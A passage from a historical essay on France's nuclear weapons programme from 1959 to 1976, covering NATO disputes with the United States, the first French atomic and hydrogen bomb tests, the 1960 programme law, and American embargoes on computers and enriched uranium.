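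Historians disagree about how sincere the Americans were. Vaïsse (2009), in *France and NATO*, calls the allied replies "a clear bid for time", and Dillon's advice supports him, at least for the summer of 1959. Goodman thinks that Eisenhower went as far as he could without breaking up NATO, and that de Gaulle cared less about common policy than about public recognition of France as a great power. Eisenhower took the same view in retirement: "It was all or nothing with him." The offer of August 1960 was substantial, and it is hard to explain why de Gaulle refused it if he mainly wanted to influence American planning. But an American president could still have ignored the committee's advice in a crisis, and de Gaulle wanted to rule that out.

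### The submarine reactor and the Mediterranean fleet

During the same months, American officials were considering whether to help France build a nuclear submarine. The French had been interested since a NATO summit in December 1957, and the 1958 amendment allowed the sale of a submarine reactor without any test of the buyer's nuclear progress. According to the State Department's *Paper Prepared in the White House* (1959), dated 19 March, Washington was working on two schemes. One would supply only nuclear material, with no classified information, and was almost ready. The other would supply a complete reactor and had been held up by security worries, but the French had agreed to run the project through their armed forces, which had security clearance, instead of the CEA. The White House thought this scheme too could go forward within two weeks.

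It would then have to sit before Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy for sixty days. Senator Clinton Anderson, a leading member, opposed it. He had the support of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who had created the American nuclear submarine fleet and regarded the submarine as the country's last major secret.

De Gaulle then gave the opponents a new argument by withdrawing France's Mediterranean fleet from NATO. The fleet was already under French command in peacetime, but the withdrawal ended France's promise to put ships under NATO commanders in wartime. *Time* reported that the promise covered a third of the fleet. CVCE's *France and NATO* (1997) dates the decision to 11 March 1959, but the Americans already knew of it on 3 March. That day Christian Herter, standing in for the dying Dulles, protested to Alphand that France had presented its allies with a fait accompli, and asked whether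 the three-power talks were still worth continuing.

French officials gave several reasons for the withdrawal. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* on the fleet records that Alphand blamed Algeria, particularly de Gaulle's "profound personal shock" when the United States abstained in a United Nations vote on it. De Gaulle told the American ambassador that NATO did not cover Africa, so France had to look after its interests there. He had assured Dulles in February that in a war the fleet would "of course rush to NATO", according to the ambassador's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to the Department of State*. Jean Laloy, of the French Foreign Ministry, traced the decision to the September memorandum. He also said that de Gaulle seemed to want his fleet to have the same status as Britain's, the embassy reported to the State Department. The comparison was poor because Britain's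 Mediterranean fleet would also come under NATO in wartime, as the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* shows.

Several of de Gaulle's officials disliked the move. General Ely, who had argued for the bomb in 1954, did all he could to talk him out of it. Louis Joxe, the senior official at the Foreign Ministry, admitted over dinner that "it looks as if we are sabotaging NATO", but insisted that de Gaulle did not intend this. The American embassy described Joxe in its telegram as plainly unhappy.

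The withdrawal changed little at sea, but it weakened the case for the reactor. American officials warned Alphand that the withdrawal would make it harder for Eisenhower to supply one. The White House paper acknowledged that it was no legal obstacle, but predicted that it would deepen the Joint Committee's distrust. On 7 May the two governments signed the lesser scheme, under which the United States would sell France enriched uranium over ten years for a land-based prototype submarine reactor, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. France would have to design the reactor itself.

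The refusal was only partly a response to de Gaulle's withdrawal of the fleet. Anderson, Rickover and the security officials had already been obstructing the deal for a complete reactor on other grounds, and the sale of material was already moving separately. The withdrawal probably ended whatever chance the larger scheme still had.

According to the U.S. State Department, the CEA asked in April 1960 to test its fuel elements in the United States because the only suitable French facility was subject to the civilian agreement with Washington, which ruled out military use.

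### American weapons on French soil

American fighter-bombers based in France were assigned nuclear missions, and Washington wanted to store their bombs nearby. In his letter of May 1959, de Gaulle refused to accept nuclear weapons on French territory unless France had "complete and permanent control" over them. According to CVCE, the United States had to move 200 aircraft out of the country as a result.

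Eisenhower seriously tried to settle both this dispute and the one over the fleet. In his *Letter from President Eisenhower to President de Gaulle* of 21 September 1959, he proposed putting the American, British and French fleets in the Mediterranean on the same footing in peace and war. He also suggested a firm agreement that neither American nor French forces would use nuclear weapons stored in France without the French government's consent. This would have given France a right much like the one Britain had over American bases.

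De Gaulle agreed to let the Standing Group study cooperation between the fleets. But in his reply, which reached Washington on 7 October, he wrote that France could accept the bombs only after the three powers had agreed that the West would not start a nuclear war anywhere in the world without a joint decision.

De Gaulle turned down a veto over American bombs in France because he wanted one over all American bombs. If the United States fired a missile from Nebraska, a French veto over bombs in Lorraine would not save Paris from Soviet retaliation. But every other ally was exposed to the same danger, and no American president could have let even one of them forbid the use of American weapons. Pierre Messmer, who became French defence minister in 1960, later said that he could not imagine the United States accepting such a right.

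### Did de Gaulle expect a yes?

De Gaulle later claimed he was certain that the request in his 1958 memorandum would be refused. He told Alain Peyrefitte, his information minister in the 1960s, that the memorandum was only a means of diplomatic pressure (Peyrefitte, 1994). He said he was looking for a way out of NATO, so he "asked for the moon", and the refusal allowed him to leave step by step.

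Messmer gave a similar account in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, an American television history. He said that the refusal gave de Gaulle a reason for building an independent nuclear force, then corrected himself and called it "in reality, a pretext". He said de Gaulle could not have believed that the Americans would accept, but felt it his duty to ask.

The dates support Messmer on the bomb. Gaillard had ordered preparations for a test five months before the memorandum, and de Gaulle had confirmed the order in July. The two recollections are less reliable on NATO, because both make a diplomatic failure look like a plan. In Peyrefitte's account, de Gaulle complains that the allies never answered him, but Eisenhower had replied within a month. The State Department did not publish that reply until 1966, so the story of an American snub could spread for years.

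French documents from 1958 are better evidence. Papastamkou found that before Dulles's visit in July, officials in Paris already did not expect the main demand to be met. They had prepared two more modest aims: to cooperate informally with the other two governments, and to bring a secret 1952 agreement on the defence of Algeria into effect in peacetime. She believes these were the real objectives. But Eisenhower offered informal cooperation, and de Gaulle made little use of it. His diplomats would probably have settled for less than he would.

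De Gaulle's persistence also suggests that the proposal was not just a ploy to get a refusal, since he had been refused by the end of 1958 but renewed the request in 1959 and twice in 1960. Spaak thought that de Gaulle was truly disappointed and turned against NATO for that reason, though Spaak also wrote, wrongly, that de Gaulle never mentioned the proposals again. But de Gaulle withdrew the fleet while the three-power talks were still going on, which suggests that he was not waiting for their result. He most likely expected Washington to reject the full demand and was ready to use the refusal to his advantage, though he would have welcomed an agreement.

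Messmer also denied that Britain's favoured treatment had caused any irritation. He said the French thought it natural for two countries with such close ties to cooperate, and that de Gaulle's quarrel with Britain was about Europe. The records of the time only partly contradict him. In the January 1959 *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles*, Dulles noted the resentment de Gaulle had shown in a talk with the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd. But de Gaulle was complaining about the United States, which he thought in effect controlled France through NATO while keeping its own forces independent. His remark to Dulles about Britain's special position is better evidence of envy.

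De Gaulle resented the secrecy. "But America intends to keep her secrets, vis-à-vis France," he wrote in May 1959, and France had to discover them "at tremendous cost". He added that the question of nuclear weapons would look quite different if the United States had shared its achievements, so more generous treatment might have softened his position. But he said he had only regret to express about the secrets, and he made demands only about the decision to use the weapons. That September, Eisenhower told him the American law was a mistake, and de Gaulle answered that he was not asking for anything.

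Others in Paris still hoped for American help. Messmer admitted that he and, to a lesser extent, de Gaulle had first believed that the 1958 amendment would give France access to American information. He called the illusion very short-lived, but said he lost it in talks with Robert McNamara, who became US defence secretary only in January 1961. Eisenhower may have encouraged the hope when he told de Gaulle that France could receive help only after it had exploded its own nuclear weapons, which made a test sound sufficient. The Joint Committee had required much more than a test, as the CEA learned in April 1960.

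## How did France build and test a bomb on its own?

France exploded its first atomic bomb without American designs or bomb material. It made the plutonium in its own reactors and designed the weapon in an office that had started in 1954 with five people. Paying for a force to carry the bomb caused more political trouble than the bomb itself, and the law that funded the first bombers passed without either house voting for it. France then took longer to develop a hydrogen bomb than any of the other four nuclear powers had.

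### Plutonium from Marcoule

The CEA had to create each stage of the nuclear industry in turn. In 1948 prospectors found pitchblende, a rich uranium ore, in the Limousin, and a small experimental reactor called ZOE started up outside Paris. Chemists extracted the first milligram of French plutonium from its fuel the next year. According to the CEA's official history, a pilot plant isolated the first gram only in 1954.

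Marcoule raised France's plutonium production from grams to kilograms. Its first reactor started in 1956 and made about ten kilograms a year, enough for one or two bombs. The plant that extracted the plutonium opened in January 1958, with remote controls to protect the operators. When Gaillard ordered preparations for a test that April, the plant had only just opened and France can only have had very little plutonium, which probably helps to explain why he set the date almost two years ahead. Two larger reactors followed, which also supplied the electricity grid from 1959 and 1960, so part of the spending on Marcoule served civilian ends.

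The weapons office grew just as quickly. *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008) describes how its head, Colonel Buchalet, set up two centres on opposite sides of Paris, one for explosives and one for nuclear research, to reduce the danger of an accident near the capital. Both soon needed annexes in less populated areas. The Champagne annex was on a First World War battlefield that workers had to clear before the scientists could move in. In February 1957 the office became a full department, and Pierre Billaud, one of its first recruits, took charge of coordinating the first device and its test. The department soon employed about 600 people, and in 1958 it became the CEA's military applications division.

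France did receive one piece of American help before the test. In early 1958 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, authorised a secret French visit to the Nevada test site. The visitors learned how to measure and analyse a nuclear explosion, but nothing about bomb design. Billaud and Journé say the visit helped only with analysing the tests of 1960.

### Gerboise Bleue

The army built the test centre near Reggane, more than 700 kilometres from the nearest large town. A safety commission under Perrin set rules for protecting staff and local people, but the equipment did not always meet them. Theatrum Belli's *13 février 1960, la France entre dans le cercle des puissances nucléaires* describes men sitting a few kilometres from the explosion with their backs turned and their heads between their knees. About one in three had dark goggles, and the rest used welders' masks.

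France detonated the bomb, code-named Gerboise Bleue (blue jerboa, after a desert rodent), on 13 February 1960. Billaud and Journé put its yield at 65 kilotons, equivalent to 65,000 tons of TNT, or four times the Hiroshima bomb. Physics Today's *France goes nuclear* (2015) gives 70 kilotons and adds that this exceeded the first American, Soviet and British tests combined. Those three tests totaled nearly 70 kilotons, so the claim holds only for the higher estimate. De Gaulle's message that day was "Hurray for France! Since this morning, she is stronger and prouder."

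Opposition had begun before the test. In November 1959 the United Nations General Assembly asked France not to go ahead. Neighbouring countries feared the fallout, and many Africans objected to a European power testing bombs on their continent while it fought a colonial war there. After the explosion Ghana froze French assets and Morocco recalled its ambassador. Nigeria broke off diplomatic relations in January 1961, after the third test. France continued the programme despite these protests. De Gaulle told a press conference on 11 April 1961 that the Saharan tests would go on, as CVCE records.

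Later that month four retired French generals seized power in Algiers while a bomb stood ready at Reggane. France exploded it on 25 April, as the coup was collapsing. Arms Control Wonk (2012) reports that Bruno Tertrais, a French defence analyst who interviewed former officials including Billaud, found the events much subtler than the popular story that Paris rushed the test to keep the bomb from the rebels.

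That was the last French test above ground in Algeria. France then moved its tests into tunnels under the Hoggar mountains, and the Évian accords of 1962, which ended the Algerian war, let it keep using the desert for several more years. The tunnels did not always contain the explosions. On 1 May 1962 radioactive gas and dust burst out of the mountain and drifted over the official observers, including Messmer, the defence minister. In 1966 France moved its tests to Polynesia and resumed testing in the atmosphere.

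An army map that France declassified in 2013 shows fallout from Gerboise Bleue spreading over much of West Africa and reaching Spain and Sicily within two weeks. No reliable count exists of how many people fell ill in the Sahara. A 2010 law offers compensation to people exposed to the tests who later developed certain cancers, but very few Algerians have obtained it. Researchers have better estimates for Polynesia. According to Routledge, the publisher of a collection of recent studies, about 110,000 people there, or 90 per cent of the population in the 1970s, could have received doses high enough to qualify for compensation.

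### The programme law

France now had to turn an experimental device into weapons that aircraft and missiles could carry. In 1960 the government put a five-year programme law before parliament to pay for this. A defence commentary from that summer, preserved by Anciens Météos, reports that the minister defined national defence as one whose needs France could meet with its own money, people and industry.

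The plan covered 50 bombers, a handful of missiles and a nuclear submarine, according to *Time*'s *Trouble on Mount Olympus*. In the Senate finance committee's report on the bill, *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Finances*, Maroselli (1960) calculated that the strike force would cost about 5 billion new francs between 1960 and 1964, out of 9.4 billion in military equipment payments due in those years. The law authorised 11.8 billion of equipment in total. *Trouble on Mount Olympus* put the strike force's cost higher, at 1.3 billion dollars, then worth about 6.4 billion new francs. It may have counted all the strike-force spending the law authorised rather than the payments due in those five years.

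Opponents mocked the future weapon as the *bombinette*, or little bomb. Institut Tribune Socialiste's *La force de frappe* (1960), an article from a left-wing weekly, reported that most of the conservatives, Radicals and Christian Democrats in the majority disliked the government's refusal to place the force within NATO and feared for the unity of the six Common Market countries. Many in de Gaulle's own party worried about the cost.

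On the night of 19 October every parliamentary group but one signed a request to send the bill back to committee. The prime minister, Michel Debré, responded by invoking Article 49.3 of the constitution, which lets a government stake its survival on a bill. The bill then passes without a vote unless an absolute majority of all deputies supports a motion of censure. Deputies who disliked the bill could stop it only by bringing down the government during the Algerian war.

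Guy Mollet opened the first censure debate (Assemblée nationale, *Séance du Lundi 24 Octobre 1960*, 1960). He called national military independence an anachronism and asked on what principle France could refuse West Germany a strike force of its own. Debré had presented the bill as the natural result of ten years' work by earlier governments, but Mollet replied that his government had only wanted to leave its successors the choice. His reply was partly fair, since the November 1956 agreement had made the prototype weapon depend on a government decision.

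Gaillard also signed the censure motion. Men who had done as much as anyone to create the French bomb were opposing the law that would put it into service. They disagreed with de Gaulle more about whether France should hold nuclear weapons outside a common allied force than about whether it should be able to make them.

The first motion failed, and the bill went to the Senate. The finance committee there accepted the government's case on cost and technology but recommended rejection on political grounds, because it thought the defence of France had become a European and Atlantic matter. Maroselli complained that the war in Algeria had left France with two under-equipped divisions in Germany instead of the fourteen it should have had, and that the bill provided nothing for civil defence. He also suspected that France's political isolation was shutting it out of the most modern weapons. On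 this view, France was partly responsible for its own exclusion, although the American secrecy laws predated de Gaulle's diplomacy.

The Senate rejected the bill on 9 November. Its motion, printed in the Sénat's *Projet de loi de programme relative à certains équipements militaires* (1960), described a national strike force as above all a political act with deep international repercussions. The Assembly debated a second motion of censure on 22 November. René Schmitt, a Socialist, urged Debré to abandon his "Maginot line of the atom" and adopt an American general's proposal for a NATO nuclear pool in which each member would have an equal vote. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Séance du Mardi 22 Novembre 1960* (1960), the motion won 214 votes, short of the 277 it needed.

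Debré replied that day that France would gladly learn secrets, buy manufacturing techniques and join common planning bodies, but he doubted that its allies would offer any of this if the French effort looked hesitant. De Gaulle had told Eisenhower a year earlier that he was asking for nothing, but his prime minister was now presenting the national programme to parliament partly as a way to get help. The American requirement of "substantial progress" gave Debré's argument some support.

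The Senate rejected the bill again, and a third censure motion failed in early December. The law, dated 8 December 1960, took effect, and the political fight then faded. Time reported that the Assembly approved the next programme in December 1964 in an ordinary vote, by 278 to 178.

### What the force cost

The government had promised that the force would be cheap. By Maroselli's count, a billion francs a year was 6 per cent of the military budget for 1961 and 17 per cent of military spending on equipment. Messmer told the senators that the big industrial investments would be over by 1965 and that there was no risk of costs getting out of control after that. According to the CEA, by the end of de Gaulle's presidency in 1969 the deterrent took 24 per cent of the defence budget and half of defence investment.

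The two sets of figures may not cover the same items, and some of the increase was planned. The 1960 law covered only the first half of a ten-year programme, and Messmer had said that spending on missile development would rise from 770 million francs in the first half to about 4 billion in the second. He had promised to find the money within a normal military budget by cutting troops and conventional weapons. The cost of the force therefore shows up less in total defence spending than in cuts to the rest of the armed forces. The Assembly anticipated this in 1960, when it moved 280 million francs from atomic work to the army. The CEA estimates that building the force cost 150 to 160 billion euros from 1960 to 1990.

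The forecasts were badly wrong for Pierrelatte, the plant in the Rhône valley where the CEA enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion. France had to build it because it could not buy bomb-grade uranium abroad. Anciens Météos' *La nouvelle loi-programme définit la politique militaire de la France*, an analysis of the 1960 law, forecast that the plant would be finished in late 1964. Costs rose far beyond the first estimates, and in the summer of 1962 the government had to ask parliament for more money and survive another censure motion. Pierrelatte did not produce its first ingot of highly enriched uranium until 1967.

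The first bombers, by contrast, arrived close to schedule. Messmer had told the senators that the Mirage IV would start joining squadrons in 1963, and the first squadron became operational in October 1964, armed with plutonium bombs.

### The hydrogen bomb

Five countries had exploded a hydrogen bomb by 1968, and Billaud and Journé compare how long each took to do so after its first atomic test.

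| Country | First atomic test | First thermonuclear test | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 3 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | August 1953 | 4 years |
| Britain | October 1952 | May 1957 | 4 years 7 months |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months |

France took more than a year longer than the United States to make a hydrogen bomb, even though the United States had no example to follow. The British case suggests that working alone doesn't explain the delay, because Britain was also still shut out when it made its hydrogen bomb. However, British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war, which gave Britain advantages that France lacked. China finished without Soviet technical help, but had received it until about 1960. Both comparisons are imperfect,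 but they suggest that a country refused foreign designs could have moved much faster than France did.

Billaud, who ran the main weapon design centre at Limeil from 1962 to 1966, blames the government. He says the defence ministry, which controlled the money, refused every request to fund research on the hydrogen bomb. The armed forces were paying for the war in Algeria and feared that their conventional weapons would suffer. They also wanted warheads soon for a bomber, a land-based missile and a submarine, all at once, and fission warheads were good enough. In May 1963 de Gaulle confirmed the choice of a fission warhead for the submarines.

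The record of 1960 supports part of this. The government promised a thermonuclear arsenal in the programme law, and Messmer told the senators that the force of 1970 would rest on the hydrogen bomb. The government had therefore formally endorsed the weapon while its officials withheld the means to build it. But in July 1962 the minister for atomic affairs gave the cabinet 1970 as the date for a first thermonuclear test. The 1968 test was early by these plans, so France was slow largely because its leaders had not planned to move faster.

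China's first bomb, in October 1964, changed their minds. It used enriched uranium, which suggested to the French that China would soon have a hydrogen bomb as well. De Gaulle made the hydrogen bomb an official priority on a visit to Limeil in January 1966 and set 1968 as the deadline. The CEA's history matches Billaud's account on these dates and on the armed forces' preference for fission. It also cites a cause of delay that he hardly mentions, which is that France had no highly enriched uranium of its own until 1967. The foreign refusal to supply uranium may therefore also have contributed to the delay.

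Billaud had an interest in blaming the ministry, but his own account also includes failures inside the CEA. In April 1967 Michel Carayol, a young engineer at Limeil, worked out the principle France eventually used. His note on it was so brief that few colleagues saw its importance, and Billaud admits that he did not react well to the idea himself. Meanwhile, the research minister, Alain Peyrefitte, had been demanding new managers and monthly progress meetings, which Billaud says damaged trust among the scientists. Carayol's idea went almost unused for five months. At a meeting on 4 and 5 September, the CEA listed it for the next summer's tests, along with two designs that Billaud believes would have failed.

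Two weeks later, help came from Britain. Sir William Cook, who had directed British hydrogen bomb research in the 1950s, had been approaching the French military attaché in London at embassy parties. On 19 September the attaché brought a short technical message from him to Paris. The French had already thought of everything in it, but it showed them which of their ideas was right. Within two days the CEA had redirected its test programme to Carayol's design. About twenty people knew of the message, and it stayed secret until 1996. In its history, the CEA credits the breakthrough to work in physics and in the laboratory, without mentioning Cook.

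Cook's motive is uncertain. Billaud and Journé are almost certain that the British government approved the contact, hoping to soften de Gaulle's opposition to British membership of the Common Market. They rely on what participants in the September meeting later told Billaud, not on a British document. If London did want a bargain, it failed to get one, because de Gaulle vetoed British entry again that November. De Gaulle seems not to have sought the help. Maurice Schumann, then the minister in charge, recalled that the general "almost had a stroke" when he heard of it.

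France exploded its first hydrogen bomb over Fangataufa atoll on 24 August 1968 and a second one two weeks later. Billaud thinks the tip saved only one or two months, since Carayol's design was already on the list. Without the tip, he says, the CEA would first have tested the principle in a smaller explosion and then in a full-scale one. His estimate assumes that both tests would have fitted into the summer of 1968. France cancelled its 1969 tests to save money, so if the full-scale test had missed that summer, it might have had to wait until 1970, unless the delay had persuaded the government to pay for tests in 1969.

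## Did withholding computers and materials slow France down?

Weak official support explains much of the delay to the French hydrogen bomb, but American policy may also have contributed. In the mid-1960s the United States refused to sell the CEA the fastest computer on the market, and also withheld bomb-grade uranium and missile guidance. The lack of American uranium delayed France and cost it a great deal of money. The computer embargo is better known because many accounts treat it as the cause of the French state computer programme of 1966, but French weapon designers already had American machines, and there is little evidence that the embargo delayed them for long.

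### The policy and its reasons

President Kennedy, who took office in January 1961, had some freedom to relax the policy he inherited. In 1962 senior Pentagon officials and the ambassador in Paris, James Gavin, argued for helping France more, partly because arms sales would bring back some of the dollars the United States was spending on its troops in Europe. Secretary of State Dean Rusk disagreed, and Kennedy sided with him.

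American officials worried mainly about West Germany. If the United States helped a second European ally build a national nuclear force, the Germans might ask why they should do without one. They believed Britain had given too little thought to how building its own bomb would affect France and Germany. Kennedy disliked separate national forces in general because he expected each one to encourage the next.

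Congress distrusted French security. When the administration considered selling France a nuclear submarine, Chet Holifield, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, objected to sharing secrets with nations "whose political structure is unstable and whose security capability is questionable", TIME reported. The charge of instability had some basis, since an army revolt had brought down the Fourth Republic in 1958.

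De Gaulle's policy gave Washington another reason to withhold help. On 1 August 1963, Kennedy made American help conditional on French nuclear policy conforming to the McMahon Act and fitting into NATO, according to *Les supercalculateurs*, a historian's outline of French supercomputing (Mounier-Kuhn, 2013).

On 20 April 1964 McGeorge Bundy, President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, set out the policy in a top secret directive, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964). The United States would oppose nuclear forces in additional states unless their governments assigned them to a NATO force, aimed them according to NATO plans and kept them for the alliance's defence except when supreme national interests were at stake. Britain had accepted similar terms for its Polaris submarines. "Given current French policy", Bundy wrote, it remained in the American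 interest not to help France develop nuclear warheads or a national strategic delivery force. The United States therefore objected less to a French bomb than to one outside allied control, although the progress test of 1958 would still have been an obstacle to helping with warheads.

The ban covered exchanges of information, sales of equipment, joint research and dealings between private companies, even through third parties. It applied to anything likely to help the French force by "significantly affecting timing, quality or costs". It also applied to anything that would identify the United States as a major supplier, even a sale of little technical value. The State and Defense Departments were to write technical guidance for the export-control agencies, which had to ask for it before making any commitment.

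Late in 1964 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, raised two pending export cases, one for uranium and one for computers. Rusk thought the directive only restated existing policy. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, he emphasised its other half, telling Bundy that officials should take "equally great pains" not to refuse France things that would make no real difference to its nuclear force. Officials therefore had to judge each sale separately. This was especially hard for computers, because the same machine could help design a bomb, a power station or an aircraft.

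### The Control Data computers

Weapon designers can seldom test a device, so they use computers to simulate explosions. A program divides the device into small zones and calculates the pressure, temperature and density of each over many very short time steps. With a faster computer, designers can use smaller zones or try more designs between tests.

In 1964 the American company Control Data brought out the CDC 6600, which ran about three times as fast as the previous record-holder, IBM's Stretch. IBM announced a large new machine, and the CEA was interested. By the end of the year two computer sales to France were waiting for a decision in Washington. Rusk had to weigh how much a refusal would slow the French programme, whether that would justify interfering in trade, and how closely a sale would associate the United States with the French bomb. He found the matter "complex and difficult"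 and put off any recommendation.

Washington then refused, but historians give different dates. Mounier-Kuhn dates the refusal of an export licence to May 1965, while *Les chaotiques débuts de la recherche informatique* (Beltran and Griset, 2006) dates the refusal of a CDC 6600 to May 1966. The earlier date fits better with Rusk's letter, since officials were already considering the sales in late 1964. The later date may be when the quarrel became public.

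In October 1966 Michel Debré, by then finance minister, reached a compromise with the US treasury secretary, Henry Fowler, that partly lifted the ban. The civilian side of the CEA could buy the machines, but its military applications division could not. The CEA received a CDC 6600 in October 1967 and an IBM 360/91 in 1968. Civilian researchers had waited 29 months for the first machine if Mounier-Kuhn's date for the refusal is right, or 17 months if Beltran and Griset's is.

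Fowler justified the remaining ban partly by citing the test-ban treaty of 1963, whose members promise not to encourage anyone else's nuclear tests in the atmosphere. In 1975, two of Henry Kissinger's advisers saw little basis for this reading (Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*), but France had just moved its tests underground. In 1966 France was testing in the atmosphere over Polynesia, so Fowler's argument was stronger then.

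The weapons division remained under the ban for about another decade. In March 1971 Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, recommended limited help with advanced computers, according to a summary in the Digital Archive's *French Nuclear History*. In 1974 he told the French that he would view a request for a CDC 7600, the successor to the 6600, favorably, and they ordered one through Control Data's French affiliate. That year American officials advised IBM not to pursue a similar sale. IBM found out about its rival's deal and protested.

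When Control Data applied for a licence in July 1975, officials held it up because their only instructions were the 1964 directive and the Fowler–Debré letters. Some officials wanted France to sign the test-ban treaty in return for the licence. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt thought a single computer was far too small an inducement for that. They suggested approving one large computer and letting the French choose the manufacturer, but Kissinger rejected this. In November a French official was still asking about the request, according to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between Roger C. Molander and M. Conze* (1975).

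In May 1976 Kissinger changed his mind and asked for an exception to the directive in his *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*. He wrote that a refusal might slow France's development of its nuclear forces somewhat but would not stop it. The French might have to improvise by combining several less advanced American computers they already owned. Kissinger also hoped the sale would make France more willing to restrict its nuclear exports. According to the Office of the Historian's *France, 1973–1976*, the French foreign minister had told him in March that he saw no reason not to go ahead with the sale of a plutonium extraction plant to Pakistan. Ford did not mark a decision on the memorandum.

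### Computing at the weapons laboratory

The Limeil weapons centre had its own IBM Stretch, the same computer model that Los Alamos and the British laboratory at Aldermaston used. Billaud and Journé count powerful American computers among the advantages that French scientists had over the Americans working on a hydrogen bomb in 1948.

Computing time was still scarce. In June 1965 the head of Limeil's fusion branch asked for all of it to write a new simulation program, which he thought was the only sure way to solve the problem. Billaud, the centre's director, refused because other weapons needed the machines too. He also believed the scientists needed an idea rather than a better program. The dispute became so bitter that Billaud removed the branch head from his post.

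By December 1965, simulations on the Stretch had shown that the fusion fuel, lithium deuteride, would burn well if it was first compressed to at least fifteen times its normal density, but nobody at Limeil knew how to do that. Early in 1967, Joseph Crozier could not explain an effect he noticed in some calculations, and his colleague Bernard Lemaire recognised it as compression by radiation. Carayol based his design on this effect, using X-rays from a fission explosion to compress a separate store of fusion fuel.

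The decisive clue therefore came from computers France already had. A CDC 6600 would have eased the shortage and might have produced the clue sooner. But it would not have stopped Carayol's colleagues from neglecting his design, or persuaded the defence ministry to pay for the research. The embargo may have contributed to the delay, but it was a minor cause.

The CEA may also not have kept civilian and military computing as separate as Fowler and Debré had agreed. Amouyal (1990), in *The Beginnings of Computing Activities at the Atomic Energy Authority, 1952-1972*, writes that the CEA bought the Stretch, the IBM 360/91 and a CDC 7600 for both civilian and military research, and that for many years it was IBM's largest customer outside the United States. If weapon designers did use the 360/91, they used a machine that Washington had cleared only for civilian work, though it arrived too late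 to matter much for the first hydrogen bomb. The later fight over a licence suggests that the weapons division still wanted its own machine.

### The Plan Calcul

In July 1966 the French government approved the Plan Calcul, a programme to create a national computer industry. Beltran and Griset give two causes, the need for computing power and the decline of Bull, France's leading computer manufacturer. Bull ran into financial trouble and came under the control of the American company General Electric in 1964, which left France without a large computer maker of its own to compete with IBM. In the common story, de Gaulle ordered the plan simply because the Americans had refused him a computer for his bomb.

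French ministers were discussing Bull in February 1964, more than a year before the earliest date given for the refusal. The archives used for *Plan Calcul* (2022), a history of the programme, also include a confidential note of 8 June 1965 on how to develop a computer industry and a full report on the industry from December 1965. If Washington refused the licence in May 1965, as Mounier-Kuhn says, the refusal could have prompted this work. If Washington refused it in May 1966, the refusal could only have sped up a plan that officials were already preparing. Beltran and Griset say that the refusal inflamed opinion.

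The plan's contents are stronger evidence against the common story than the dates are. According to Mounier-Kuhn, the plan aimed to produce a range of medium-sized business computers, and its proposal for a large scientific machine, known as P4, remained very vague. A government that mainly wanted to replace the CDC 6600 would have put P4 first. The government also went ahead with the plan even though the compromise of October 1966 met the civilian CEA's immediate need before the new industry had produced anything. The sale of Bull gave France an industrial reason for the plan, and the embargo helped its supporters present it as a matter of national independence.

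The state put the programme under Robert Galley, who had come from the Pierrelatte enrichment project. It backed a new company, the Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique (CII), and founded a research institute, IRIA, in January 1967. CII's first large machine, the 10070, was a renamed American computer, the Sigma 7 from Scientific Data Systems. The company then developed its own Iris models from the American design. The most powerful, the Iris 80, came out around 1970 and roughly matched two large IBM models of the 1960s. CII built about a hundred Iris 80s. It did better with a small computer, the Mitra 15, which sold nearly 8,000 units by 1985.

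None of this freed the weapons laboratory from American suppliers, as its order for a CDC 7600 showed. CII also failed to become the self-supporting business the government had wanted. According to *Plan Calcul*, the state ended up as CII's funder, entrepreneur and customer. IRIA struggled at first to find money and industrial partners, but it survives as Inria, France's national computer science institute.

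In 1973 CII joined the German company Siemens and the Dutch company Philips in a European venture called Unidata. The French government abandoned Unidata in 1975, and the next year CII merged with Honeywell-Bull. This was the old Bull, which had passed from General Electric to Honeywell when Honeywell bought General Electric's computer business. The merger returned Bull to majority French ownership, but Honeywell remained a large shareholder.

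Meanwhile, French customers outside the weapons programme kept buying American computers. According to Mounier-Kuhn, France had 148 large computers of all makes in 1969, more than any other country except the United States. Control Data had 32 machines there, seven of them from the same series as the 6600.

### Uranium and guidance

Under the agreement of 1959, Washington let the CEA buy some enriched uranium for the land-based prototype of a submarine reactor. In June 1964 the CEA asked for 63 kilograms of uranium-235. Rusk accepted the Atomic Energy Commission's view that the amount was of marginal importance and that a refusal would cause only "minor technical inconvenience". But he feared that the French would see a refusal as a broken promise and as a hint that France no longer contributed to the common defence, so he urged Bundy to approve the request quickly.

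The CEA could not improvise with uranium for weapons as it did with computers, and had to wait until 1967 for the first output of its costly plant at Pierrelatte. Until then it could not build the warhead that de Gaulle had chosen for the submarines. Billaud and Journé describe the warhead as bulky and say it contained so much enriched uranium that it was hard to make safe. The wait probably did not delay the submarines, which entered service only in the early 1970s.

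Judged by the directive's measures of timing and cost, the refusal to supply uranium was the most effective of the American refusals. It also left France with an enrichment industry that it might not otherwise have built. In the 1970s France and several partner countries built a much larger civilian enrichment plant, Eurodif, near Pierrelatte, and sold its services in a market that the United States had dominated.

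The effect of refusing missile guidance is harder to measure. According to Mounier-Kuhn, the United States refused in 1958–59 to transfer an inertial guidance system, which uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to track a missile's movement without outside signals that an enemy could jam. France had to develop its own, and its first land-based missiles became operational in 1971. But it was also developing the rockets, warheads and submarines during those years, so nobody can say how much of the wait was due to guidance.

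The first French nuclear force hardly depended on any of these things. The Mirage IV bombers carried plutonium bombs, needed no missile guidance, and refuelled from tanker aircraft that the United States had sold to France. When Bundy issued his directive in April 1964, the first Mirage IV squadron was six months from entering service.

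## Why did de Gaulle turn down Polaris?

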